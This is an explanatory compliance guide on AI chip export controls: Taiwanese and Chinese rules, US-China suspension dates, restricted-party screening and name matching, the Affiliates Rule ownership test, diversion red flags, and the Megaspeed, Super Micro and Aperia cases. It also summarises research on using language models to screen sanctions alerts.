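**Taiwan** requires permits to export "strategic high-tech commodities" and keeps its own list of restricted companies. It added Huawei and SMIC to that list in June 2025, years after the United States had restricted both. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so this check often comes first. A customer not on the US Entity List may still be on Taiwan's list, so a seller that ships from Taiwan has to screen against both.

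### China's export controls and their suspension

China controls exports of materials that chipmakers and toolmakers need. It began requiring licenses for seven rare earth elements in April 2025. That October it added much broader controls, which covered more rare earths, the equipment for processing them and some battery materials.

Some of China's suspended export controls followed the same logic as the US foreign direct product rule. O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) explains that foreign companies would have needed Beijing's approval to reexport goods made with Chinese inputs from one foreign country to another. For rare earths, the threshold was as low as 0.1% of a product's value. TrendForce reports that ASML relies on Chinese rare earths for critical components, so ASML could have needed China's permission to ship a machine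 from the Netherlands to Taiwan or the United States.

China paused the October measures for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) notes that the United States paused its Affiliates Rule as part of the same truce. In November 2026, both governments extended their pauses by only two months.

| Measure | Current date |
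|---|---|
| Samsung's and SK Hynix's 2026 US licenses | End on December 31, 2026 |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths and other goods | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | Suspended until about January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |

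Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* gives the date when the suspension of the October controls ends, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) covers the ban on exports to named American organizations. If the truce collapses, a seller might have to screen its customers under the Affiliates Rule in the same week that a supplier loses access to Chinese materials.

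Even during a suspension, exporters must apply to China's Commerce Ministry before sending dual-use goods to the 16 entities, and the April 2025 licensing rules for rare earths remain in force. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that general licensing requirements for gallium and the other minerals also continue, as does a ban on exports to US military users or for military purposes. A chip supplier that also sells to the Pentagon may therefore have trouble getting materials that its competitors can still buy.

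### Chinese pressure on buyers of US chips

Even when the US licenses a sale to a Chinese customer, China's government can discourage the customer from buying. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. That September, the regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D.

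This pressure is harder to track than a published rule because it may reach buyers through a meeting or a phone call, and they may not want to tell a foreign supplier about it. Before setting chips aside, a seller can at least ask a Chinese buyer to confirm that it has any domestic approval it needs. Otherwise the seller may spend months getting a US license for an order that the buyer then cancels.

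### A service contract caught between two laws

IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Under such decrees, a supplier may be unable to comply with both the sanctions and Chinese law.

Suppose ASML sold an immersion machine to a Chinese memory maker in 2025 and agreed to service it through 2030. The MATCH Act then becomes law, the Netherlands declines to match the US controls, and in August 2027 the United States starts requiring a license to service the customer's plant. The machine breaks down in September. If ASML sends an engineer without a US license, it risks US penalties and losing the American components it needs for all its machines. If it refuses, it breaks its contract because of a foreign restriction, and China may penalize it.

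ASML could try several ways out:

- **Apply for a US license.** This is the only way to do the repair without breaking US law. ASML should apply for a whole year of maintenance as soon as the rule appears, since a stopped production line can't wait months for a decision.
- **Ask China for an exemption.** Rules that China's Commerce Ministry issued in 2021 let it order companies in China not to comply with a foreign law, but a company can apply to be excused from the order. ASML's Chinese subsidiaries could use this procedure if it applies to their case. They should first check how it fits with the 2026 decrees.
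- **Rely on the contract.** If the agreement promises service only as far as US and Dutch export law allow, ASML can argue that it hasn't broken the contract at all. A Chinese court might not accept this, but ASML would be in a much weaker position without such a term.
- **Settle with the customer.** ASML could refund the unused part of the service fee or pay compensation. A customer that accepts has less reason to complain to the authorities, though they could still act on their own.

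A matching Dutch law could end the US control and let ASML deal with one licensing office instead of two, but China could treat a Dutch restriction as foreign interference, just as it would an American one. European law also offers little protection. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but the only US measures it lists concern Cuba and Iran.

ASML also couldn't train the customer's own staff or guide a local repair company by phone, because both count as servicing under the June text. The customer could stock spare parts before the rule took effect, while exporting them was still lawful. The parts would keep the machine running for a while, but they would not replace software updates or an engineer who can realign the lens.

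## Screening customers and their owners

A chip sale can require a license because of who takes part in it, even if the chip's destination and use are both lawful. The seller has to compare the names in the deal with several official lists, then find out who owns the companies that aren't on them. It has to repeat both checks during a long agreement because the lists and the owners change.

### What a match on each list means

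The US Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury each keep lists of restricted parties. The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* combines them into one searchable file, but a match can mean anything from a ban to a request for more checks.

| List | Agency | What a true match means |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | License required for the items named in the party's entry |
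| Military End-User (MEU) List | BIS | License required for the items in supplement no. 2 to part 744 of the EAR |
| Unverified List | BIS | Red flag, because BIS could not verify this party in an earlier transaction |
| Denied Persons List | BIS | No dealings that would violate the party's denial order |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | Treasury | US persons generally may not deal with the party, and some entries also trigger an EAR license requirement |
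| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Limits on investing in the company's securities, not on selling it goods |

The combined list is only a search aid, so before acting on a match, the seller has to read the official entry for the exact restriction. The combined list also leaves out foreign governments' lists, such as Taiwan's.

### Which parties to screen

A seller should screen the other parties to a sale as well as the customer. According to BIS, a seller needs a license if a company on the Entity List is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee (such as a freight forwarder), the ultimate consignee or the end user. If the only listed party is the forwarder, the seller can replace it, but should first ask why the customer chose that forwarder.

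The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes an intermediate consignee as an agent, which may be a bank, that takes possession of the goods to deliver them. A bank that only lends money or handles a payment doesn't fit that description, but the seller still has to screen it against Treasury's lists.

A data center tenant receives no chips, so it may not be a party to the sale as BIS defines the term. The seller should still screen it, because the remote access rule already requires information about the tenant's owners, and a listed tenant would be a serious warning sign about how the customer will use the chips.

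### How name matching works

Screening software first normalizes each name by converting it to lowercase, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and expanding abbreviations such as "Ltd." Expanding abbreviations can introduce errors, since "St." may mean "Street" or "Saint." The software then scores how similar the name is to each name on the list and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold.

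A common score uses edit distance, the number of letters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. One version is:

score = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ letters in the longer name)

Suppose the Entity List names an imaginary company, Zhiqiang Technology Co., Ltd. Its Chinese name is 志强, which is "Zhiqiang" in pinyin, mainland China's standard romanization. The older Wade–Giles system, still common in Taiwan, gives "Chih-ch'iang," and a Hong Kong company would probably write "Chi Keung." The table leaves out "Technology Co., Ltd." and compares eight customers' names with "Zhiqiang" after normalization.

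| Customer's name | Same Chinese name? | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Qiang | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| Zhiqang (typing error) | Yes | 1 | 88 |
| Zhiqing | No | 1 | 88 |
| Zhejiang | No | 2 | 75 |
| Zhang | No | 3 | 63 |
| Chih-ch'iang | Yes | 4 | 60 |
| Chi Keung | Yes | 4 | 50 |
| Beijing | No | 4 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold finds more spellings of the listed name but raises more false alarms:

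| Threshold | Correct matches found, out of 4 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 2 | 1 |
| 60 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 |

A threshold of 60 would cause more false alarms than the table suggests. "Zhejiang" is a Chinese province and "Zhang" is one of the country's most common surnames, so many harmless companies would be flagged. Generic words also cause false alarms. Leaving "Technology Company Limited" in both names raises Beijing's score from 50 to 88.

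Phonetic methods compare sounds instead of letters. Soundex keeps the first letter of a name and turns the consonants after it into digits. It gives "Zhiqiang" and "Zhejiang," which are different names, the same code, Z252, but it gives "Chih-ch'iang" and "Chi Keung," which are other romanizations of "Zhiqiang," the code C252. Jaro-Winkler, another widely used score, gives extra weight to the start of a name, so it also does badly when "Zh" becomes "Ch." The search tool of Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, combines both methods with a newer one, according to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021).

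Converting the name works better than lowering the threshold. If the seller asks the customer for its name in Chinese characters and converts them to pinyin, "Chi Keung" becomes "Zhiqiang" and scores 100. The software should treat traditional and simplified characters as equal, because computers encode 強 and 强 as different characters. Several Chinese names share the pinyin spelling "Zhiqiang," so the seller should confirm a match with the company's registration number and address.

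No official match-score threshold exists. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend one and tells users to set their own according to their risks. Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine* reports that most of its customers choose 80%, but the same match can score 80 in one program and 65 in another that calculates scores differently. A seller can test its setting by running several spellings of listed names through the software and counting how many it finds.

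### How often screening gets it wrong

Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested whether large language models do better than these older methods. The two Federal Reserve Board researchers took 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from Treasury's sanctions lists. They paired each one separately with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variation that should match and a lookalike that shouldn't, for a total of 2,756 pairs. Eight language models and several conventional methods scored every pair from 0 to 100.

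At thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and found about 11% more of the true matches. The four smaller models found as many matches and produced 80% fewer false alarms.

The larger models were also far slower, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons that conventional methods finished in seven milliseconds. At that speed, comparing 300 customers with a list of 10,000 names one pair at a time would take more than two weeks. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade that accepted identical names and pairs with a conventional score above 98, rejected pairs below 45, and sent the rest to a language model. This cut the time by 45% without losing accuracy.

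However, the test provides little evidence about Chinese companies. All the names and addresses came from ten Western countries, which Allen and Hatfield chose partly because they could check the results. Many of the variations were abbreviations such as "Int'l," which are much easier to match than different romanizations of a name.

Transliteration was the main problem in a November 2026 experiment reported in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026). Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 12,200 fictional customers, 1,200 of them based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Conventional matching with a threshold of 85 found every listed person whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, 90.5% of those with Cyrillic names spelled in Turkish, and only 69% of those with Arabic names spelled in Turkish. A second method, which used a language model to compare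 meanings and scripts, raised the figure for Arabic names to 74%.

Huyut then had three language models decide which alerts to dismiss. The models passed far fewer innocent customers to investigators than a simple date-of-birth rule did. But after Huyut excluded 21 faulty test cases, the models dismissed 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people, and the rule dismissed none. The experiment covered people, not companies, and Huyut deliberately made many of the cases hard, so a chip seller shouldn't expect the same rates.

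The first search made the larger errors, and a language model that reviews its alerts can't recover a match that the search missed. Better models may not remove the difficulty either. Huyut notes that in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a test on real sanctions records, language models' mistakes were concentrated in names that crossed from one script to another. Sellers could sensibly search in every script available, let a model rank the alerts, and have a person dismiss an alert only on firm evidence, such as a different registration number.

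### The Affiliates Rule's ownership test

Even perfect name matching misses a listed company's unlisted subsidiary. Before September 2025, Entity List restrictions generally didn't cover legally separate subsidiaries. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the Affiliates Rule, extended them to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more. BIS was concerned that listed companies were setting up new firms faster than it could list them.

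The rule counts owners on the Entity List, the MEU List and parts of the SDN List, and adds their stakes together. If two listed parties own 30% and 20% of a customer, the total is 50% and the restrictions apply. If the owners face different restrictions, the customer gets the strictest ones, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake. In Baker McKenzie's example, a company owned 2% by an Entity List party and 48% by an MEU List party faces the Entity List terms.

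For a chain of companies, the seller checks each link in turn and doesn't multiply the percentages. A company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties counts as listed when the seller checks the next one down. In these examples, A and B are listed, and M is an unlisted company between A and the customer.

| Who owns what | Stake that counts | Restricted? | Result of multiplying, which BIS doesn't use |
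|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 30% of the customer and B owns 20% | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| A owns 50% of M, which owns 50% of the customer | 50% | Yes | 25% |
| A owns 49% of M, which owns all of the customer | 0% | No | 49% |
| A owns 30% of the customer and 60% of M, which owns another 20% | 50% | Yes | 42% |

The rule applies only to foreign companies, and not to those owned by parties on the Unverified List or under denial orders. It also covers a listed company's own foreign offices, such as the Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company, which the Entity List didn't automatically cover before.

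### Ownership, control and headquarters

The Affiliates Rule depends on ownership, not control. If a listed company owns 40% of a customer and appoints most of its directors, the restrictions don't apply automatically, but BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* notes that a seller also can't proceed if it has reason to know that the customer is a front for a listed company, however small that company's stake.

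The headquarters test for advanced chips is separate and can give the opposite answer. Each customer below has its headquarters in Germany.

| Who owns the customer | Affiliates Rule, when in force | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted Shanghai company owns all of it | Doesn't apply | License required |
| A listed Dubai company owns all of it | Applies | No license required |
| A Japanese company owns 60%, and a listed Chinese company owns 40% and appoints most directors | Doesn't apply, but red flag | Probably no license required |

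For advanced chips, the headquarters test already catches most subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. The Affiliates Rule would extend coverage more for joint ventures, listed owners based outside the D:5 countries, and ordinary equipment. Many Entity List entries cover everything subject to the EAR, so the rule could affect a company that sells network switches or cooling systems, even if it has never had to consider where its customers are headquartered.

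### Preparing for the rule's return

The Affiliates Rule is suspended through Sunday, January 10, 2027, under the US–China truce, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't revised it in the meantime. National Law Review says the rule returns on January 10, but the first stay was to run through November 9, 2026, with the rule returning on November 10. By the same pattern, the rule would return on Monday, January 11. A seller can avoid the question by not completing a doubtful shipment that weekend.

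When the rule first took effect, shipments already on their way had 30 days to finish, and a temporary license covered some joint ventures and some deliveries to partner countries for about 60 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's latest extension notice includes no new grace period, so companies shouldn't plan on one.

A seller should use the remaining weeks to find every delivery due on or after January 10 and work out who owns the parties to it. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advises companies to ask whether their screening vendors can trace owners or only match names. For important customers that the rule would cover, Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) suggests starting license applications now and planning how to wind down the relationship if BIS denies a license.

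The seller should record exact ownership percentages, not just whether the total reaches 50%. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower and hasn't yet responded to them. If it chose 25%, a seller with the percentages on file could identify the affected customers in an afternoon.

### When the seller can't establish ownership

Private companies might not publish their shareholders, and some registries are closed to foreigners. The seller's duties under the Affiliates Rule depend on what it already knows.

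If the seller knows that a listed party owns part of the customer but can't find out how much, Red Flag 29 applies. The seller must resolve the question, get a license or find a license exception before it ships. If it applies for a license, it has to name the listed owner, describe its inquiries and explain why they failed. If BIS finds that listed parties own less than 50%, it returns the application because no license is needed on this ground.

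If the seller knows of no listed owner, Red Flag 29 doesn't apply, but BIS can still penalize the seller under strict liability. Not knowing who the owners were can reduce the penalty but doesn't rule it out. ArentFox Schiff notes that BIS hasn't said how much checking it expects when nothing looks wrong, and asks how BIS will decide an application if it can't determine the ownership percentages either. For a large order of AI servers, a seller would find it hard to defend a web search as its only check.

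Lawyers disagree on whether Red Flag 29 applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says it does. That reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which suspended "all changes" that the Affiliates Rule had made, because Red Flag 29 was one of those changes.

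The disagreement matters little for advanced chips. A seller that can't identify the customer's ultimate parent can't complete the headquarters test, which is in force now. OFAC also applies its own 50% rule, which the BIS suspension doesn't affect, to companies owned by parties whose property it has blocked. The seller should hold the shipment until the customer provides a shareholder register or other verifiable evidence.

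### Screening again during the contract

A result is reliable only for the day of the search and the facts the seller had. These events should prompt a new check:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The government adds a name, alias or address to a list | Every party in open orders, and its known owners |
| The customer's shareholders or their stakes change | The 50% sum and the ultimate parent's headquarters |
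| The customer gives a new delivery address | The address, the company operating there and the destination's license rules |
| A new forwarder, bank or tenant joins the deal | The new party and its owners |
| A party merges or changes its name | Its old and new names, in every script |
| The screening software changes | The seller's test names and its threshold |

Exporters need to search addresses as well as names because the Entity List includes some addresses where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. A company at one of them can trigger a license requirement even if its name isn't listed.

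A listed company's stake in a customer can reach 50% without the listed company buying anything. Suppose it owns 49 of the customer's 100 shares. If the customer buys back and cancels two shares from other investors, the listed company owns 49 of 98, or 50%. A customer can also become restricted without any change in its shares if the government lists an existing owner. The seller therefore has to screen the owners' names as well as the customer's.

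The EAR don't set an interval for these checks. For a multi-year chip agreement, a reasonable schedule would be:

- an automatic search of all parties and known owners every day
- a confirmation of ownership from the customer before each quarterly delivery
- a final search on the day of shipment

The daily search can still miss a change made that day. The Consolidated Screening List updates at 5:00 a.m. Eastern time, but a BIS rule can take effect as soon as the agency files it. BIS filed its latest Affiliates Rule notice at 4:15 p.m. If it added a customer to the Entity List at that hour, effective immediately, the screening list wouldn't show the addition until the next morning at the earliest. Someone should therefore check the Federal Register's new filings just before the goods leave.

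Daily searches also repeat old false alarms. The software can hide an alert that someone has already dismissed, but it should show the alert again if the customer's details or the list entry change. Otherwise a decision made in the first year could hide a true match in the third.

For each check, the seller should keep:

- the date and time, the lists searched and their versions
- every name and address searched, including names in Chinese characters
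- the software version and threshold
- each alert, who dismissed it and on what evidence
- each owner's percentage, the source and the date of the information

The EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five years. In a three-year agreement, the seller should keep the first ownership check until five years after the last delivery, because later decisions may depend on it.

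## Judging the risk that chips will be diverted

A customer can pass every name and ownership check and still send its chips on to a forbidden buyer. Official lists include only companies that a government has investigated and decided to restrict, which can take years. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips, in 2024 but did not add it to the Entity List until November 23, 2026.

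Sellers therefore also have to judge the risk of diversion, which is when chips go to a destination, user or use that the seller had no permission to supply. They do this mostly by asking whether the order makes sense for the company placing it.

### BIS's red flags for AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags for AI chips, in addition to the general ones in the EAR. Several also apply to customers in the United States, because they can send chips abroad. The right-hand column lists evidence that might resolve each flag.

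| BIS's red flag | Evidence that might resolve it |
|---|---|
| 1. The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022 | Accounts, named clients and financing that explain the new demand |
| 2. It received some before then, but far more afterward | The same, plus proof of where the earlier chips are |
| 3. It gives only a home address, for more chips than one person could use | A lease for the place where the chips will run |
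| 4. It has little or no presence online, or its website differs suspiciously between languages | Company filings and references from known clients |
| 5. The installation address or the ultimate parent's headquarters is unknown | A site address and a shareholder register |
| 6. The consignee is a business with no use for many AI chips, such as a freight forwarder | The real end user's name, confirmed with that company |
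| 7. Its address matches or resembles a listed party's | Proof that the two companies are separate |
| 8. The end user's premises are a law office, virtual office or shipping company | A visit to the site where its staff work |
| 9. The purchaser is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country where a license is already required | The license, or an exception that applies |
| 10. The data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | Utility contracts and floor plans |
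| 11. A cloud provider can't or won't affirm that its users aren't headquartered in China | A list of tenants and their ultimate parents |

Some of these flags are much more informative than others. The first two between them catch almost every growing AI company, because demand for these chips took off only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A new company that wants a lot of chips is ordinary, but one that also gives a virtual office as its address needs a good explanation.

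### What BIS asks sellers to do

BIS recommends seven steps for new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1:

- Check when the customer was incorporated, and whether that was after October 2022.
- Find out whether its owners or ultimate parent have their headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.
- Compare the order with the customer's line of business.
- Tell the customer which destinations need a license before doing business with it.
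- Get a certificate that names every party and the intended use, and rules out weapons and military-intelligence uses.
- Get the data center to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that it can run the servers.
- Look more closely at data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of AI servers, because they could train large models for Chinese companies.

BIS considers a site visit or an independent audit best practice for the written confirmation. It also suggests asking resellers for the next buyer's name and address, and checking the answers for contradictions, such as a phone number from the wrong country. A customer's refusal to sign can itself be a red flag. BIS forbids exporters to "self-blind" by avoiding such questions.

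Later rules have made parts of this guidance out of date. The notice it recommends covers only countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so a seller who still uses that wording won't warn a Malaysian customer about the November 2026 license requirement. The guidance also focuses on training AI models, but the remote access rule covers other uses of rented computing power too. Since January 2026, BIS has also required recipients of H200-class chips sold to China to show that they have sufficient security procedures.

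### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed started as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors, and became a separate business in 2023, a few months after the first US chip controls. Its chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang), was little known in the industry. By mid-2024 she had committed to buy $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the next year, according to Tom's Hardware.

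From 2023 through November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. Thairath Online attributes these figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data and adds that more than half the chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal then.

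Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes several warning signs about Megaspeed. When New York Times reporters visited the company's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of its directors were based in China. Alibaba had reportedly lent the company money, with its Malaysian business as collateral. According to an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office, Megaspeed bought chips through a subsidiary of Inspur, a sanctioned Chinese company, and US officials found some of the chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center.

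Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation. A company that rents out servers doesn't need many office staff, and one that serves Chinese clients may well have Chinese directors and lenders. Only the location of the chips could show whether this was a lawful rental business or a smuggling operation.

### Nvidia's halt to sales and its audit

In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, who left the company in August. Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June. The Justice Department later took the lead in what became a criminal investigation.

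A no-sell list binds only the company that keeps it. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls. He says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 and asks whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. A seller that cuts off a customer should also cut off the customer's subsidiaries and tell its own distributors and server makers about the ban, since they may otherwise keep supplying them.

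In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one." But Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in those warehouses. Grunewald also notes that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

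If Nvidia's later account is right, the suspicion that those 50,000 chips went to China was wrong, but the account doesn't explain why a company whose business is renting out chips kept so many in warehouses. A count also shows only where chips are on the day someone counts them, so officials and sellers want location checks that continue after delivery.

Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Jensen Huang told House committees on December 1, 2026, that to his knowledge Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China," according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. The Justice Department has not charged the company.

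Reuters reviewed internal documents covering 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, but these don't settle the matter either. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* notes that they don't identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. The total combines equipment orders with deposits and loans, so it isn't comparable with the $4.6 billion of imports.

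Two of the entries show how closely one customer was involved. According to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions had a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion recorded for 615 computing systems, and an order of $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, so if the systems were similar, the deposit was about as large as the full price of the hardware. A supplier might have learned more by asking Megaspeed where its money came from than by asking only who owned its shares.

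### The Entity List addition

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, citing the risk of diversion. The addition took effect the same day, two days before formal publication, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Exports to the seven now need a license, which BIS presumes it will deny. The other six include Apex and Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex never diverted restricted chips. Malaysia said it would tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven.

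The delay had caused an argument inside the government. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, but that "commerce has the pen." Commerce has not explained why it waited. A seller can't assume that officials have reviewed and cleared a customer just because the customer isn't listed.

McGuire also criticized the listing itself because BIS left out "Footnote 4," a designation that extends Entity List restrictions to more foreign-made goods. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, leading AI chips are subject to the EAR wherever they are made, so the listing covers them anyway. The omission matters more for less powerful foreign-made chips.

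The listing may also miss an Indonesian subsidiary. None of the seven companies is in Indonesia, but McGuire named PT Megaspeed International as a Megaspeed subsidiary, and "PT" is an Indonesian company form. While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, the listing doesn't automatically cover subsidiaries it doesn't name. An exporter of cooling equipment could therefore screen the company and find no match, but it should still treat the Megaspeed name as a red flag.

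Nvidia plans to hire three compliance and security officers, who will report to the chief executive, and to require a tracking tool at some data centers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The officers also need a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive, because no one with a personal tie to a customer should decide whether to sell to it.

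### The Super Micro and Aperia prosecutions

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the California server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to a summary of the indictment in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that a company they call "Company-1" bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China. They trace $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025.

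The indictment doesn't name Company-1, but Bloomberg's sources identify it as OBON, a Bangkok firm that was a public partner in Thailand's national AI strategy, according to The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026). Prosecutors were still gathering evidence in late 2026. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that they had asked Nvidia for information on both Super Micro and Megaspeed, treating Nvidia as a witness and not a target.

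In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI estimates that the case involves about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million. Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, and Megaspeed held the same status. These cases suggest that a distributor should do its own checks even when a customer has that status or a role in a national AI plan, rather than assume that someone else has already vetted the customer.

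The allegations against Super Micro's people and Aperia's chief executive remain unproven. Epoch AI lists a much smaller case that ended in a plea deal, involving a company called Hao Global and 1,776 H100s.

### Comparing an order with the buyer's electricity

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that Company-1 couldn't store or use all the servers it was buying. A seller can often notice such a mismatch with a short calculation:

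power needed = chips × power per chip × overhead

"Power per chip" should include the chip's share of the whole server. Nvidia specifies a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its eight-chip H100 server and about 14.3 for the B200 version, or roughly 1.28 and 1.79 kilowatts per chip. Overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. A factor of 1.3 is reasonable for a hot climate and brings the totals to about 1.66 and 2.32 kilowatts per chip.

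To apply this to OBON, the $2.5 billion first has to become a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes a sale of 308 servers for $92 million, or about $299,000 each. At that price:

- $2.5 billion ÷ $299,000 = about 8,400 servers
- 8,400 × 8 = about 67,000 chips
- 67,000 × 1.66 kilowatts = about 111 megawatts

Epoch AI instead assumes about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. Together, the chips would need about 159 megawatts. Either result agrees with Grunewald's figure of over 100 megawatts. He adds that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data center capacity in total, so OBON would have needed a large share of it.

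OBON had announced much less capacity. Structure Research's *OBON partners with OneAsia for AI initiative in Bangkok, Thailand* (July 2024) called OBON's hosting contract "multi-megawatt." An announcement by the data center company OneAsia (2024) described "4K" clusters of H100s with a speed of 16,000 petaFLOPS, which matches about 4,000 chips. One such cluster needs less than 7 megawatts, and 67,000 chips would fill about 17 of them.

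A mismatch like this doesn't prove diversion, because the buyer may have leased space elsewhere or may be storing servers until a new building gets its power connection. But the buyer should be able to produce the lease or the utility contract, and if it can't, the seller has an unresolved red flag.

In a long agreement the seller should keep a running total. Suppose a customer has 12 megawatts and orders 2,000 B200s every quarter:

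| Delivery | Chips delivered so far | Power needed, megawatts | Fits within 12 megawatts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Second | 4,000 | 9.3 | Yes |
| Third | 6,000 | 13.9 | No |

A seller that checked only the first order would approve all three orders. The seller also has to ask about chips from other suppliers, because the customer may have counted the same 12 megawatts toward those chips too.

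The calculation is less useful when a customer actually has a large data center, because it could divert a few hundred chips without leaving an obvious gap. Sellers also shouldn't ignore sites below BIS's 10-megawatt mark, which corresponds to about 6,000 H100s, because 758 H100s are enough to exceed the remote access rule's threshold and need only about 1.3 megawatts.

### How many chips reach China unlawfully

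Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, with more weight on the first. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces that total for false or exaggerated claims, then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China that sell smuggled chips by the amount each sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

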